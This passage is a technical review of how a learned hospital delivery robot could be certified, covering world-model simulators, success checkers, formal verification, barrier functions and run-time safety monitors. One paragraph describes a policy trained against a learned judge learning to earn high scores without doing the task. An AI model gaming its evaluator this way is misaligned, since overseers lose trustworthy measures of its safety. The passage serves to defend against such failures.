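At four deliveries an hour, this is 20 dangerous failures per million hours, or 20 times the target. This technique is called importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues point out that researchers have used it for self-driving cars, but the result can be biased because the real mix of situations is hard to model. If the estimate of how often patients grab the arm is ten times too low, the estimated failure rate will also be ten times too low.

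Stress testing without such a calculation is still good for finding faults to fix. Lee also describes a form of it that looks for scenes in which one system fails and another doesn't. The ward robot's manufacturer could use this after each update to look for deliveries that only the updated robot gets wrong.

### Video models as simulators

Building a conventional simulator of a ward means modelling every bed, tube and blanket. A learned video simulator, usually called a world model, is instead trained on videos to predict what the cameras would see after a given movement. The policy uses the predicted pictures to choose its next movement, and the model predicts again.

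In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted the video model Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials, which covered eight versions of a policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones.

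The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this could be partly luck because there were only four kinds of change.

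The team also reported a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. To calculate it, researchers compare each condition with those the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and record the largest difference in real success rate. They record zero if there are no such errors, then average the values over all conditions. With four conditions, if the simulator swapped only one pair and their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points, the result would be 0.06.

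These results compare versions and conditions, while Badithela and colleagues compared individual trials of one policy. A simulator could rank eight versions correctly and still be poor at predicting which deliveries fail. A certifier also needs the failure rate, not just a ranking, and the Veo simulator was less accurate here, predicting lower success rates than the real ones. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in its simulated runs. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, so a 15-minute tray delivery would need more than 110 of them end to end.

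Long runs are difficult to simulate because each predicted picture is based partly on the previous one, so small errors grow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 short simulated segments joined into complete runs. Several models started plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted or objects turned into other objects. Attractive video could also be misleading. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse at reproducing real outcomes (a correlation of −0.45), since a model that produces a still picture whatever the robot does has a perfectly steady background.

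Ma and colleagues built the model GigaWorld-1 from these lessons. They report that it beats a strong competitor by 14.9 per cent, but this figure averages six measures of the videos, such as image quality and how closely the arm follows its real path, and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates. To test that agreement, they compared simulated and real runs of four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competing models, which often overestimated success.

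Such optimism is worse for safety than the Veo simulator's pessimism because it hides failures. Paired runs can correct an average for either bias, but they can't reveal a particular dangerous scene that the simulator showed as harmless.

World models may be more useful for discovering dangerous behaviour than for measuring how common it is. The DeepMind team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated both scenes with a real robot and real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. Once a real robot has repeated a failure, the evidence for that failure no longer depends on the simulator's accuracy.

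### Who decides that a run succeeded?

People watched and scored every simulated run in the Veo study. That is impractical for a million runs, so most simulators use a program called a checker, which might count a delivery as successful if the tray is within 10 centimetres of the bedside table. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) names the two ways checkers go wrong. A phantom success is a run that got credit without fulfilling the instruction. Many benchmarks end a run as soon as it meets the checker's criterion, so a robot that swings the tray past the table would pass. A silent failure is a run that fulfilled the instruction but got no credit, for example because the patient took the tray by hand.

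*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers, and sorts them into four families by who or what does the judging.

| Family | Example on the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | A nurse watches each delivery | Slow and expensive |
| Written rules and formal checks | A program measures where the tray ends up | The rule may leave out something important |
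| Learned models | A vision-language model watches the video | It may be wrong about scenes unlike its training data |
| Signals from the robot's own model | The policy's uncertainty about its next movement | The policy can be confident and wrong |

Their main conclusion is that verdicts become less credible as they take fewer resources to produce, come earlier and are made more often. This is a pattern across families and has exceptions. A rule that reads the exact position of a simulated tray takes almost no resources to run and is completely reliable about that position, but the hospital may care about something other than whether the tray is on the table. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

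Learned judges can be applied to any task. Ma and colleagues trained one to score simulated runs from 0 to 3, based on whether the outcome matched reality and how faithful the video was. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave exactly the same score as people 87.8 per cent of the time. Its weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large errors more, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Ma and colleagues call this near-perfect agreement, but the judge and people gave different scores to about one video in eight.

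Like human reviewers' mistakes, these errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the ward robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of successes. It will report about 9 + 20 = 29 failures, nearly three times the true number. If engineers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

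Here this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1 per cent, which is right. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough for this calculation, so Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report the two kinds of error separately, with the number of labelled runs behind each.

They also want researchers to measure a judge's errors on the kind of run it will score in use. One judge in their survey was eight percentage points less accurate on generated video than on recorded video of the same tasks. Two studies that used world models to rank policies did not measure their judges' errors on generated video. The human labels need checking too, by having two people score the same runs and reporting how often they agree.

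A judge needs stricter validation if developers also use it to train the policy. Training rewards high scores, so the policy may learn to earn them without doing the task. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training, using both the training judge and a panel of judges not used in training. If the training judge's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, only a quarter of the improvement is confirmed. They also recommend searching deliberately for failures that the judge scores as successes, much like stress testing the robot itself. Robotics researchers have yet to do this for learned judges. The ward robot's manufacturer should at least keep its training judge out of the safety case.

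### Should regulators run the simulations?

The new UN rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that the simulations they rely on are credible. Under a more ambitious proposal, a regulator or test house would run simulations itself, maintaining a library of simulated scenes that each robot's policy would have to pass before sale and after every update.

The case for a shared library of simulated scenes is that it tests behaviour directly and quickly enough to keep up with monthly retraining. Every manufacturer's robot would face the same scenes, so hospitals could compare products. If a robot pulled out a patient's drip tube, the regulator could add that scene to the library, and every other manufacturer's robot would then have to handle it. The library could also include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a patient collapsing against a robot's arm.

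To validate a simulator, the regulator would need real runs paired with simulated ones for each type of robot, because a simulator can give credible results for one policy and worthless results for another. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of 2,500 real runs that took 100 hours of human work. At that speed, 300 pairs for each of 20 combinations of task and ward would take 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person. That is feasible once but much less so every month, and runs with actors playing patients would be slower than the tabletop tasks in that evaluation.

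Manufacturers would also train their robots to pass. The regulator could keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly, but a manufacturer could still learn the simulator's general quirks, such as grippers that never slip. A shared simulator would expose the whole industry to the same errors. If it drew blankets badly, every company's robot could pass with the same fault, whereas separate simulators would have different errors. A safe robot could also fail because an object appeared from nowhere in the simulation, so manufacturers would need a way to appeal.

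These costs are easier to justify if regulators use simulation mainly to reject robots. When a robot fails in a simulated scene, the manufacturer can stage a safe version with props or a dummy and see whether the real robot fails too. A pass is harder to check because nobody can repeat a million uneventful deliveries in the real world. Regulators should give a pass only as much weight as the paired runs support, and still require real trials for the failures the simulator predicts poorly.

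## What can be proved about a robot's behaviour?

Engineers who test a robot, on the ward or in a simulator, see only a sample of what it might do. Formal verification methods aim to cover every case mathematically. They require a model, which is an exact description of the robot or part of it, and a property, which is an exact statement of a requirement. Engineers then prove that the model always satisfies the property, or have a computer check every case. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed such work in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and argued that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot.

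### Stating a property and checking it

The ward robot's safety case claims that the robot releases a tray only if the patient's wristband matches. In linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time, engineers can write this as

G (release → match)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". So the formula means that at every moment, if the robot is releasing a tray, then the wristband check has reported a match.

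A robot that never released a tray would also satisfy this property. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system could likewise keep aircraft apart by grounding them all. Engineers therefore add a property that requires something useful to happen:

G (request → F deliver)

F means "now or at some later moment", so the delivery rule requires every request to lead eventually to a delivery. The wristband rule is a safety property (something bad never happens), and the delivery rule is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A delivery a week later would still satisfy that rule, so a hospital would probably want a time limit, which other logics can express.

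A model checker is a program that starts from the model's initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state in which the robot releases a tray without a match, it prints the steps that led there, a counterexample that often shows engineers what to fix. The method is automatic, but the number of states can become too large to search. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double it, so 20 variables allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion.

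In theorem proving, a person builds a logical argument with the help of a program that checks each step. One argument can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible speed. Building one has usually needed a specialist, and a failed attempt doesn't produce a counterexample. Luckcuck and colleagues list examples including model checking for pilotless aircraft and proofs about control algorithms for surgical robots.

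### Decisions and the reasons for them

A complete robot is too complicated to model in full detail, so engineers usually verify its parts separately. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | In an aircraft | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | Autopilot | Steering round a chair |
| Rules | Follows written rules | Rules of the air | Checking the wristband |
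| Principles | Handles situations the rules don't fit | Airmanship | Leaving a delivery unfinished to clear a fire exit |

The principles matter when no rule applies, or when following a rule would do more harm than breaking it. For example, a drone about to crash should enter forbidden airspace over empty land rather than come down in a populated area.

Checking rules and principles is much easier if the program stores its decisions explicitly. Fisher and colleagues favour a "rational agent", a program that separately records what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it is meant to achieve (its goals) and what it has chosen to do (its intentions). A model checker can then examine why the program acts as well as what it does. For example, a car might break the speed limit because its record of the limit is wrong, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident.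 Engineers would correct the first problem but might leave the second behaviour alone, even though the speed could be the same in both cases.

Researchers have used a model checker to verify a household robot's decisions. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Care-O-bot, an assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers could check its decisions because groups of high-level rules controlled its movement, speech and lights. Residents could add their own behaviours, and the researchers provided a way to verify those too.

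The ward robot's learned policy has no list of rules or beliefs to check. When decisions aren't explicit, Fisher and colleagues recommend testing the system in scenarios designed to expose bad decisions, but this has the same limits as other testing. The manufacturer can, however, take some decisions away from the policy. The policy could send a request to release a tray, and a short handwritten program could open the gripper only after a wristband match. A proof about that program would hold whatever the policy did, provided the policy had no other way to open the gripper. This works for the wristband check because the rule is simple, but it doesn't work for judging whether a patient is reaching for the tray.

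### Proofs about movement

Quantities such as distance and speed vary continuously, so engineers can't list every state a moving robot could be in. One solution is to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could get into from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set contains no collisions, the robot is safe whichever of those starting states it begins in.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to prove that a robot is safe. One is set-based reachability, which checks one particular controller. Engineers start with a region of states, such as all distances from 2 to 3 metres and all speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. They calculate a region certain to contain every state that could follow, then repeat the calculation from that region. Each calculated region is slightly too large,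 and the excess can build up, so a safe robot may appear unsafe.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest set of states from which the best possible controller could keep the robot safe. Engineers usually solve its equations on a grid, which is practical for up to about six variables. Wang and colleagues needed five variables for a simple car on a race track, and their grid had about 159 million points. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 50 values for each variable, the grid would have about 6 × 10²³ points.

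A control barrier function can avoid the grid. It is a formula, h, that gives each state x a number, which is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. For every state in the safe set, the robot must have an available command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, only slowly close to the edge, and not at all at the edge. A controller that always picks a command meeting this condition therefore never takes the robot out of the safe set.

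Suppose the ward robot is driving towards a patient who is standing still. It must stay at least 0.3 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by up to 1 metre per second every second. The obvious formula is the distance d minus 0.3. It fails because a robot that is still moving at 0.3 metres can't stop instantly. A better formula also subtracts the braking distance, which for a speed v is v²/2:

h = d − 0.3 − v²/2

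Under full braking, the distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. If engineers choose α(h) = h, a robot moving at 1 metre per second must obey these limits:

| Distance to patient | h | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1.0 | Hold speed or brake |
| 1.0 m | 0.2 | Brake at 0.8 m/s² or more |
| 0.8 m | 0 | Brake at the full 1.0 m/s² |

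The proof depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halves their effect, a robot 0.8 metres from the patient will still be moving at about 0.45 metres per second when it reaches them. In Wang and colleagues' race-track example, one common way of building a barrier wrongly counted many unsafe states as safe because it ignored the car's limits on acceleration and turning.

Engineers can protect against this by proving the condition for the worst braking and the fastest patient they consider possible. This shrinks the safe set, so the robot has to keep further away or move more slowly. They can also use the barrier in a filter that corrects the policy's commands while the robot runs.

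Finding a valid formula is the hard part because no general method exists. For systems with many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network to represent the barrier. A trained barrier may make a useful controller, but it isn't a proof until someone shows that it meets the condition throughout the safe set.

### How large a neural network can engineers verify?

To verify a neural network, engineers specify a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The region might contain every laser scan with an object less than half a metre ahead, and the forbidden output might be "drive forward". A verifier searches for an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the network will not produce a forbidden output for any input in the region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

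Proving how a neural network will behave is difficult because many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. A network with only 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, patterns of on and off. Verifiers rule out most patterns without trying them, but the time they need can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) report in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that all existing verifiers are practical only for relatively small networks, far smaller than a vision-language-action model.

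Corsi and colleagues therefore split the policy in two, in a design they call FEARL. A large controller reduces pictures and instructions to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses this list and readings from simple sensors to choose the action. In the indoor version, the sensor readings are 11 laser distances and the actions are turning left, turning right and driving forward. The module has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 weights.

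Only the safety module needs verification, and the proof has to cover every list of numbers that the controller could send. A certified property therefore holds even if the controller mistakes a patient for a curtain.

The verifier gives a statistical guarantee rather than a strict proof. It divides the possible inputs into regions and certifies those it finds safe. Corsi and colleagues set it so that, with 99.99 per cent confidence, the module breaks a safety rule in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. For inputs outside that volume, a shield checks each action as the robot runs and replaces any unsafe ones.

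They tested the design on three simulated tasks, one of them with two different controllers:

| Task | Inputs certified | Runs with a violation, without → with shield | Successful runs, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action controller | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
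| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The longest verification took 55 minutes. Corsi and colleagues then tried the indoor design on a real wheeled robot, a Stretch 2, for which they certified 77.1 per cent of inputs at a lower confidence of 97.6 per cent. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on, but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs with it off. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way.

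The shield seems to help, but 18 runs without a collision by themselves only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a collision in a run is below about 15 per cent. The guarantee is also much weaker than the ward robot needs. If the robot met every possible input equally often, the guarantee for the custom indoor controller would allow a violation in up to 0.5 per cent of 78.9 per cent of its decisions, or about 0.4 per cent of all decisions. At the simulation's rate of four decisions a second, that is up to about 57 violations an hour. Not every violation would hurt someone, and the shielded robots had none in the tests. But a real robot meets some situations much more often than others, which can raise the limit further.

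Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method covers only dangers that simple sensors can measure. It would not cover their example of a robot putting a glass too near the edge of a table. On the ward, the method would miss any danger that a laser scanner near the floor cannot detect.

### Turning a proof into certification evidence

An assessor needs to know which claim a proof supports and which version of the software it covers. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate most of this record-keeping. They start with a model in RoboChart, a language in which engineers draw a robot's control software as a diagram of states and transitions, each with an exact mathematical meaning. The work then takes four steps:

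1. An engineer enters a requirement in a template, such as "When … occurs, … shall also be seen".
2. A program turns the completed sentence into a formal property.
3. A verification tool checks the property against the model. FDR handles the order and timing of events, PRISM handles probabilities, and Isabelle is a theorem prover.
4. A program attaches the result to the matching claim in the safety case and removes any earlier result.

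Once the model and an outline of the safety case exist, only the first step is manual. The safety case also records failed checks, but engineers still have to look up the counterexample in the verification tool.

One of the worked examples is a robot that delivers mail between eight offices. Its battery holds 20 units, each move uses one, and the charging station restores four at a time. One requirement was that the probability of running out of power at each office be below 0.5. The diagram has only 8 states and 11 transitions, but PRISM had to examine 643,972 states once it included positions, battery levels and so on. PRISM confirmed the requirement for all eight offices, taking about 40 seconds for each.

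Yan and colleagues proved that an underwater vehicle's safety software can't deadlock, meaning it can't reach a state where it can do nothing more. They had to use Isabelle for the proof because FDR couldn't handle the real numbers in the model.

This automation would be useful whenever the ward robot's manufacturer changed the handwritten software, because it could repeat every check and update the safety case. It would be less useful for the monthly retraining. If the model assumes that the learned policy may request any action, retraining doesn't change the model, and the checks will give the same results even if the new policy is much worse.

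### Where a correct proof can mislead

Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out", because the result is only as accurate as the model and the property. A model leaves things out by design. The barrier calculation for the ward robot left out wet floors, slopes and the time the brakes take to respond. Engineers can add each of these, but they cannot prove that a model is complete, just as they cannot prove that a hazard list is. Program model checking analyses the actual code instead of a separate model. This removes one source of error, but the analysis is slower and still needs assumptions about the ward.

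Perception is a more serious gap. Engineers can prove that the base stops whenever the camera system reports a person in its path. To prove that the system reports every person, they would need an exact description of all the pictures that show one, which the semantic gap prevents them from writing. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues call for new languages to specify what a vision system should do, perhaps with a stated probability of being right. Until such specifications exist, engineers have to assume correct detection, so the proof doesn't cover any patient whom the robot fails to recognise.

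The property itself may be wrong. Suppose the ward robot scans a patient's wristband and gets a match, but a nurse calls it away before it releases the tray. It drives to the next bed with the match still in its memory and releases the tray there. The robot has satisfied G (release → match) but given a patient the wrong medicine. The property should have required a match with the patient receiving the tray.

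Some of Yan and colleagues' requirements are also weak. A mail robot could have a 40 per cent chance of running flat at a particular office and still pass. In another example, a robot must drop a flag when it detects a dangerous gas. The check tests only whether the robot's events happen in an allowed order, so a robot that froze as soon as it detected the gas would pass. Engineers would need the separate deadlock check to find that fault.

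Fisher and colleagues suggest basing the properties to prove on how people qualify for the same job, then adding the abilities that examiners take for granted. For example, a pilot would notice if a wing came off, although no rule requires pilots to keep checking for it. A nurse would also notice an empty medicine cup, so someone has to decide whether the ward robot must notice it too.

### Checking the methods against each other

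Each method misses different things, so engineers can use one to look for errors in another. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) combines three methods. A model checker covers every state of a simplified model. A simulator includes more of the physics but covers only a sample of situations. Experiments are the most realistic, but researchers can do only a few.

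Webster and colleagues applied this approach to BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. The robot should let go of a leg only if the person is looking the right way, has a hand in the right place and is applying the right pressure. The ward robot has a similar problem when it hands over a tray. They built a model of the handover for PRISM, ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated person, and did experiments with the real robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

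At first, the methods gave conflicting results for some requirements. Webster and colleagues used these conflicts to find and correct errors in their models and in how they had expressed the requirements, and repeated this until all three methods agreed.

Finding the conflicts was probably the most valuable part, because a team using only one method could have missed the errors. The final agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the researchers kept making corrections until the results agreed. New experiments after the last correction would be a fairer test. All three methods also used the same written requirements. If those had left out something important, such as whether the person's other hand was free, the results could have agreed without revealing the danger.

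*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of a robot arm meant to catch spent rocket stages in orbit. The arm has to find a good place to grip, make contact there with the right force and pull the object in without a collision. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that verification began when the system was almost complete, so the researchers had to fit their models to existing software.

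One team wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that converts restricted English into temporal logic. They used the program verifier Dafny to prove properties of the grasping algorithm, and generated monitors to check requirements while the system ran. The monitors could detect faults that the team deliberately introduced. When the team ran the system in simulation and on a physical test rig, they found that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware, which neither the proofs nor the simulator had revealed.

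Engineers can plan for such surprises by testing each assumption in a proof. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes how researchers used Dafny to verify the link between a simulated Mars rover's software and its surroundings, then added a monitor to check that the proof's assumptions held as the rover ran. The ward robot could measure how quickly it slows each time it brakes, and reduce its top speed if the floor is more slippery than the proof assumes. This monitor can't protect the first patient if the robot only discovers that the floor is wet while braking hard to avoid them.

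Engineers have no agreed way to combine a proof, a set of simulations and a few experiments into one level of confidence. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues also ask how to be sure that different methods are checking the same property. For the ward robot, "match" could mean a value in memory for the model checker, a simulated patient's number in the simulator and a real wristband in the experiments. An assessor should ask the manufacturer to show that the three correspond, because otherwise the robot could give the medicine to the patient in the next bed.

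## Can a safety monitor vouch for a learned controller?

Nobody can yet prove that the ward robot's learned policy is safe, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. Engineers can instead certify a run-time monitor, a simpler component that watches the robot while it works and can warn, correct or stop it.

A sorting program shows why this can work. Suppose a fast but complicated program puts a hospital's patient list in alphabetical order, and nobody can prove it correct. A short program can check that the result is in order and contains the same names. If either check fails, the computer sorts the list again by a slow, simple method that engineers have proved correct. The final list is always right, even if the fast program makes mistakes.

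The computer scientist Lui Sha applied this principle to control systems in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) describes. Monitoring a robot is harder than checking a sorted list. A computer can discard a badly sorted list, but nobody can undo a collision, so the monitor has to act in time to prevent harm.

### Switching and filtering

Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls the high-performance controller, the high-assurance controller and the decision module. On the ward robot, these could be the learned policy, a short program that brakes, and a rule for switching between them. The policy drives until its next command would put the robot where braking could no longer keep everyone safe. The decision module then switches to the braking program, and switches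 back once the robot is safe and stable. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the decision module and the fallback controller in advance, but not the policy.

A safety filter keeps the policy controlling the robot but sends the motors the safe command closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 1 metre per second and the fastest safe speed is 0.6, the filter sends 0.6. The barrier condition is one way to calculate that limit.

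In both designs, the monitor must keep the robot in states from which the fallback still works. The barrier formula does this by subtracting the braking distance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. The monitor, Auto GCAS, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers didn't need to prove anything about the pilot, and a monitor for a learned policy is likewise designed to work without proof about the policy.

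### Where the evidence has to come from

Because the monitor's proof doesn't depend on the policy, it doesn't become harder as the policy grows, and engineers needn't repeat it when they retrain the policy. This would suit the ward robot's monthly updates. The manufacturer still needs evidence, but for different parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Scanner | It detects everyone in the protected area and reports its own faults |
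| Decision module | It works out correctly, and in time, when to brake |
| Brakes | They stop the robot as quickly as the decision module assumes |
| Connections | The policy cannot bypass or delay a stop |

Assessors know how to handle most of this table because they can assign a performance level to a scanner and its brakes. But they certify only that the robot keeps to one particular limit, which is much less than certifying the policy.

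The policy's quality still matters when there is a monitor. Suppose the policy would hit someone once in 100 hours without one. To meet the target of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the monitor must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of those cases. If retraining makes the policy ten times worse, the same monitor will let through about ten times as many collisions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats Simplex as a complement to testing and proof.

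### A stopping rule for the ward robot

The simplest useful monitor brakes when someone is too close. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the usual formula for the distance a robot needs:

distance = v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ is the reaction time from measurement to braking, and a is the braking deceleration. Suppose the ward robot travels at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while braking, so it needs 0.7 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the monitor must trigger a stop when the nearest person is 1 metre away.

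The arithmetic is easy to certify. For the rule to protect a patient, all of the following must hold too:

- **The scanner detects the patient.** A scanner near the floor can detect feet but miss an arm hanging from a bed.
- **The measurement is recent.** If the robot relies on a map that is two seconds old, a patient could have walked 3 metres since.
- **The reaction time is the worst case.** It has to include a busy computer and a delayed message.
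- **The brakes work as assumed.** If a wet floor halves their effect, the robot needs 1.2 metres plus the margin.
- **The patient stands still, or the rule allows for their movement.** The robot takes 1.2 seconds to react and stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in that time, which raises the distance to 2.6 metres plus the margin.
- **The patient doesn't appear too close.** If someone steps out from behind a curtain half a metre ahead, the robot will still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it reaches them.
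- **The distance starts at the robot's outermost part.** This may be the outstretched arm or the tray.
- **Stopping is itself safe.** A hard stop must not throw hot tea off the tray.

A robot that stopped whenever anyone came within 2.6 metres would hardly move on a busy ward. Driving more slowly would shorten this distance. At half a metre per second, the robot needs 0.23 metres for its own movement and 1.1 metres for the patient's, or about 1.3 metres plus the margin.

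A safety layer by Thumm and Althoff applies a similar rule to robot arms. As Wan and colleagues describe it, the layer allows a movement only if the arm can stop completely before a person could come within its range. Thumm and Althoff used it to train a policy in simulation with recorded human motion. The ward robot couldn't follow this rule throughout a delivery, because a patient has to be within the arm's reach to take a tray. For the handover, the robot's designers would have to limit the arm's speed and force so that contact does no harm.

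### Calibrating a learned monitor

No simple formula predicts whether the arm is about to knock over a drip stand, so engineers may train a monitor to predict it. The monitor gives each situation a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold from past examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, adapted it to robot warning systems. A simple version for the ward robot would work like this:

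1. Engineers define "unsafe" exactly, for example as the arm touching a drip stand within the next two seconds.
2. They collect situations that really did turn out unsafe, say 19 of them, with the score that the monitor gave each one beforehand. A low score means danger.
3. They find the highest of the 19 scores, which belongs to the unsafe situation that the monitor rated safest.
4. They set the monitor to raise an alarm at that score or any lower one.

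If a twentieth unsafe situation is exchangeable with the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The monitor misses the new one only if its score is the highest, and the chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that 1/(N + 1) is the lowest miss rate engineers can guarantee with N unsafe examples. With more examples than they need, they can set the threshold below the highest few scores to get fewer false alarms. Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 examples for a 5 per cent miss rate. In tests on real driving data, their system stayed within its guaranteed miss rate with few false alarms.

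The proof doesn't require a good monitor. A monitor that scored situations at random would also meet the 5 per cent limit, by raising an alarm about 95 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also covers only the average chance of missing a new unsafe situation, taken over all the sets of 19 examples that engineers might have collected. If the examples are independent, about 38 per cent of teams that follow these steps will get a monitor whose true miss rate is above 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a particular monitor's miss rate is no higher than 5 per cent, a team would have to test it on about 59 new unsafe situations and see it catch them all.

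The average also covers every kind of unsafe situation, so it can hide poor performance at night, just as an overall success rate can. Misses may also occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found no strong correlation between misses in two sets of driving data.

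For the ward robot, the miss rate itself is the biggest problem. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of dangerous situations can at best cut accidents to a twentieth of what they would be without it. To guarantee the rate of one in 10,000 from the earlier example, engineers would need 9,999 unsafe examples. They could get that many only from simulation, and simulated examples may not be exchangeable with real ones.

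A monitor's alarm threshold can fail badly when conditions change. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for vision-language-action models in simulation. They set one learned monitor to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but on tasks it hadn't been trained on, it raised them in 26.5 per cent. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered scenes, which helps only if the alterations resemble what the robot later meets.

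### Can a humanoid still stop?

A walking robot needs a monitor to judge whether it could stop safely if someone pressed the emergency stop button now, a question that hardly arises for wheeled robots. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to make this judgement for the Unitree G1. The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it elsewhere and put it down. Its emergency stop was a fallback controller that brought it to an upright stance with its arms in a set position.

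Sun and colleagues recorded states during the task, recreated them in a simulator and triggered the fallback there, because testing thousands of stops on the real robot would have wrecked it. They labelled a state unsafe if the robot then fell or hit something. Most states are easy to stop from and add little to the network's training, so they started with three recorded runs, looked for states where the network predicted poorly, and sampled those more densely in each new round. Trained on about 7,300 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 88 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 78 per cent when trained on a similar number sampled evenly.

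Engineers can make the monitor more cautious by moving its threshold:

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cautious setting | 99% | 62% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94% | 94% |
| Simulation, permissive setting | 82% | 99% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94% | 70% |

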